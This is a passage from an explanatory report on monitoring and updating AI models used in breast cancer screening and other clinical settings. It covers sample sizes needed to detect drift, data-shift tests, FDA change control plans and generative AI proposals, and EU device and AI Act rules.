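The adjustment only partly worked. The researchers wanted the model's recall rate to be at most 2 percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 barely met this target, and at Service 2 the model's rate was still 5.3 points higher than the first reader's. The new thresholds did not cause all of the improvement, because the women screened differed from week to week. At Service 1, the first readers' recall rate rose from 3.8% to 4.7% between the two periods.

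The higher thresholds may also have reduced sensitivity, but the 9,266 live cases included only 73 cancers, too few to measure any loss. If the model had flagged 90% of them, the margin of error would have been about 7 percentage points either way, and each threshold applied to only some of the 73.

The project also found obstacles unrelated to accuracy. The NHS screening software could not import the model's results automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which the model did not give. Eight of the nine services that the researchers interviewed still used paper worksheets to direct the work, which a model can't read. Testing the model on stored images would not have revealed this reliance on paper.

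### How soon monitoring can detect a problem

Monitoring usually compares a rate in one period with the same rate in another. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each period is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance). For a recall rate that rises from 5% to 10%, the calculation is

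n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430 women

For a sensitivity that falls from 90% to 80%, it is

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 196 cancers

The second figure counts only women with cancer. At the rate in the London study, 73 in 9,266, a service has to screen about 25,000 women to find 196 cancers. Smaller changes take far more:

| Change to detect | Cases needed per period | Women screened per period |
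|---|---|---|
| Recall rate from 5% to 10% | 430 women | 430 |
| Recall rate from 5% to 6% | 8,200 women | 8,200 |
| Sensitivity from 90% to 80% | 196 cancers | 25,000 |
| Sensitivity from 90% to 85% | 683 cancers | 87,000 |

The two London services together screened enough women in less than a week to detect a doubled recall rate. They would have needed five or six months to reach 196 cancers, and as long again for the comparison period. If a service knows from a large earlier test that sensitivity was 90%, it can compare the new period with that fixed figure, which takes about 86 cancers, or 11,000 women. But the earlier test may have used different machines.

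If the model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it will have missed about 20 additional cancers by the time 25,000 women have attended, and there is still a one in five chance that the comparison won't detect the fall. Hospitals can rely on monitoring to warn them quickly of a large jump in the number of people flagged, but not to detect a moderate loss of sensitivity before it harms patients. They therefore can't count on it to make up for weak evidence of sensitivity when a model is released.

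Even these figures are optimistic for cancers. In a silent deployment, two human readers check each case without the model's help. Once the model replaces one of them, a tumour that both the model and the remaining reader miss is not counted until it causes symptoms or the next screening round finds it. Measured sensitivity can therefore stay high while true sensitivity falls.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. With 52 weekly comparisons at 5% significance, a service should expect two or three alarms a year when nothing has changed. At 1%, it should expect about one every two years, but each comparison would need about 640 women instead of 430 to detect a doubling. Kelly and colleagues found large differences between weeks, which cause more alarms than the formula predicts.

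Monitoring small groups of patients is harder still. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable check of a subgroup needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, which they equate to roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the cancer rate in their own live data, finding that many cancers would take 19,000 to 25,000 examinations. If the subgroup made up a tenth of the women screened, the programme would have to screen about 190,000 to 250,000 women in total.

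### Signals that come before the outcomes

Because outcomes arrive slowly, hospitals also monitor what they can measure immediately, such as missing values, software versions in image headers, the distribution of scores and how often staff reject the model's suggestions. *Safe AI for health and beyond* (Abroshan, Burkhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a free program that compares new records with a stored reference set. One of its methods, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of scores were below 0.2 last year and 55% are below it this month, the gap at 0.2 is 25 percentage points. Another method trains a classifier to distinguish old records from new ones. If the classifier does better than chance, the data have changed in some way.

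A change in the data is not necessarily harmful. A classifier could easily tell mammograms taken in 2016 from those taken in 2023 by the look of the images, even if the deployed model's decisions had not got worse. With enough records, a statistical test will also detect differences too small to matter. Someone has to examine each alarm these checks raise, and a team that receives too many will soon stop examining them.

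Better care can also make a model out of date. Abroshan and colleagues illustrate this with records from the main US cancer surveillance programme. A model of five-year breast cancer survival trained on patients diagnosed between 1982 and 1992 may underestimate the survival of later patients, because treatment has improved.

Successful treatment can also distort the monitoring. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 15 cases. The records then show sepsis in 15% of flagged patients instead of 30%, so the model appears to have got worse because its alerts helped prevent cases. If developers retrain it on these records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk. A staged release helps because developers can compare these outcomes with those of similar patients in wards that don't yet have the model.

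A fixed set of test cases gives the fastest warning that a model supplied by another company over a network has changed. A registry could send the same 500 invented reports to its language model every night. If about 5 answers normally differ from the previous night's and 40 differ tonight, the supplier has probably changed something. The check requires no new labels, but it shows only that the model has changed, so the registry would still have to find out whether the new answers are better.

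### Permission for future changes in the United States

In the US, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) describes changes the manufacturer plans to make. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application. The law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022.

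The FDA's guidance divides a plan into these parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make, and whether they will be the same at every site.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update to users. It sets the pass criteria in advance.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

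The test data have to be separate from the training data and represent the patients the device is intended for. A version that fails the criteria can't be released under the plan. Comparing each version with the originally authorised device also gives some protection against bio-creep, the slow decline that a series of small losses can cause.

The London study shows how such a plan might work. A supplier could list a new threshold for each site as the one planned modification and use the researchers' target, a recall rate at most 2 percentage points above the first reader's, as a pass criterion. Service 1 would have met this criterion, with a recall rate of 6.7% against the first reader's 4.7%, but Service 2 would have failed, with 10% against 4.7%. The supplier would then have had to find another threshold that met every criterion in the plan or stop. A good plan would also set a minimum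 sensitivity, since any model can meet a recall target by flagging fewer women. The sample sizes above suggest that the supplier would need stored images of cancers from similar machines to test that minimum.

A plan does not cover a new medical purpose. For example, a program that assists radiologists needs a new review before it can clear mammograms without a human reader. A change that the plan did not describe also needs a new review, even if it improves the results. Some of the most disruptive changes in earlier sections happened outside the device, such as when another company updates the X-ray machine or a hospital changes its laboratory codes. The manufacturer's plan applies to these events only if it includes a response to them.

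Manufacturers have mostly used change plans to release one tested version after another. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, notes that as of November 2024 the FDA had not approved any device with a model that keeps learning during use.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

Generative models, which produce text and other open-ended output, are difficult to fit into this arrangement because it is hard to list all their possible changes in advance. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, the FDA asks for advice on how to regulate devices that use these models. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy.

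Many generative AI-enabled medical devices rely on a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that another company supplies and may update. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a range of controls on changes, from only requiring the manufacturer to document a change in its own quality records to requiring FDA authorisation before the change is put into use. The agency also asks how manufacturers should detect a supplier's changes to the model. Under one proposal, the model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file that device makers could refer to in their applications.

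The discussion paper's position on what to test is close to that of the Norwegian testers. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, quotes the paper as proposing to evaluate the final device as users will receive it, "not the foundation model standing alone or other isolated subcomponent". Testing would start with benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks, and continue with clinical confirmation. The confirmation could be a test on stored patient data, a silent deployment or a prospective study, depending on the risk. After release, the manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of outputs and monitor for drift.

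The most far-reaching question is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that earlier FDA guidance already allows this exchange, but the agency has been reluctant to make it. She also identifies a gap in the present rules, which require new tests after release when the manufacturer changes the design. A generative device's performance can drift without any distinct change to trigger those tests.

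The calculations for screening suggest that monitoring after release can replace evidence gathered before release better for some risks than for others. Monitoring would reveal within days that a device was sending far too many people to hospital. But if the device missed one in five cases of a rare emergency, a hospital might not have enough cases to notice for years, so evidence gathered before release is very hard to replace for that kind of error.

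The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. One dispute is over who should be responsible for a device's safety and performance. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and other care providers want developers to be responsible, because they consider developers best equipped to evaluate the device.

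A second dispute is over what a test should establish. The FDA is considering a "competency-based" evaluation, modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that such an evaluation implies a general competence the device may not have. It prefers tests of each task the device is meant to perform, with a statement of where the device is unreliable. It also opposes letting a broad risk category automatically determine the type of review, and it asks the FDA for examples of when a silent deployment provides good enough evidence.

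Before this discussion paper, manufacturers and hospitals already disagreed about whether monitoring needs new rules. In a 2025 request for comments, the FDA noted that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*. AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, replied that existing quality rules already provide strong mechanisms for monitoring. MedTech Dive quotes its warning that duplicate requirements would put patient safety and innovation at risk. The American Hospital Association told the agency that existing rules do not yet fully account for bias, invented output and drift. Hospitals keep using a model after the sale, so it is not surprising that they see a gap in the rules.

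### European rules and the position of a registry

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, private organisations called *notified bodies* assess all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. For high-risk devices that a notified body has certified individually, the manufacturer needs that body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For most diagnostic software, the notified body certifies the manufacturer's quality system and checks samples of the technical documents. The manufacturer must then report plans for substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers, and the notified body decides whether it needs to assess them.

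The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including medical devices with AI that need a notified body's assessment. Manufacturers will have to manage risks, keep logs, demonstrate accuracy and robustness, and monitor their systems after sale. A system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the Act, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exemption resembles the American change control plan.

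Hospitals must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system's operation and, where they control the input data, make sure the data are suitable. A hospital that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. Adjusting a threshold within the supplier's documented procedure should not trigger those duties, but a clinic that picks its own threshold to cut its workload might take them on.

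None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until August 2028, the device rules alone govern an update to a mammography program.

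A cancer registry's software probably falls outside both laws. Software is a medical device in the EU only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. Under European guidance, it must also work for the benefit of individual patients, and the guidance gives software for epidemiological studies and registers as an example that does not. Norway applies the device rules through the European Economic Area, so a model that suggests codes for national statistics is unlikely to be a device there. The AI Act does not list coding for statistics as a high-risk use. US law also defines a device by its intended medical use, so the result would probably be similar.

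The Norwegian registry's legal position depends on how it uses the coding model. If it used the same model to decide which women should come back for an examination, or to alert a doctor to a patient's recurrence, it would find it much harder to argue that the software served only statistics. As long as the model is used only for statistics, no outside body has to approve a retrained version. Data-protection law still applies, but it does not set a limit on miscoded tumours, so the registry has to choose its own tests, limits and conditions for rollback.

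### Approval before each change or validation at each site

One view of safe updating is that an independent body should examine the evidence for a change before any patient is exposed to it. A related argument for making developers responsible is that the developer knows how it built the model, can collect thousands of cancer cases for a test and can fix any problems it finds, while a single clinic can do none of this. One review also serves every hospital, whereas a hundred hospitals testing separately would duplicate the work, and the smallest would do it badly or not at all.

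The other view is that a clinic can't infer from results elsewhere how the model will work on its own machines. Kelly and colleagues write that it is unsafe to assume one threshold will work in every deployment, and they recommend introducing such models in phases, with calibration to the local environment and continuous monitoring. Repeated *local validation*, in which each site tests the system on its own recent data, follows from this view. It also covers changes that are never submitted to a regulator. When the recall rate of the model in Scotland tripled, the model itself had not changed, so there was no new version to approve.

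There are good objections to both prior approval and local validation. Prior approval takes time, and patients get the older version in the meantime, even if the new one would find more tumours. Local validation lets a clinic choose the threshold that suits its staffing, but the clinic can't measure how many cancers it misses as a result. The British service with the fewer live cases in the London study contributed 3,220 eligible examinations in about two months. At that rate, the service would need well over a year to examine the 25,000 women required for a useful comparison of sensitivity.

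The sample sizes suggest splitting the checks between individual sites and a pooled analysis. A site can check its inputs, scores and recall rate within days or weeks, and some faults will show only there. Measuring sensitivity requires data pooled from several sites. Ten services of the average size in the London study could together examine 25,000 women in a little over a month.

But pooling can hide a fault at one site. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at one of ten equal services and stays the same at the others, the pooled figure falls only to 89%. By the same formula, detecting that drop would take about 14,700 cancers in each period, or nearly 1.9 million women. The affected service would have to find the fault another way. For example, it could notice that its machines had new software or that its scores had shifted, and then test the model on stored cancer cases from the same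 type of machine.
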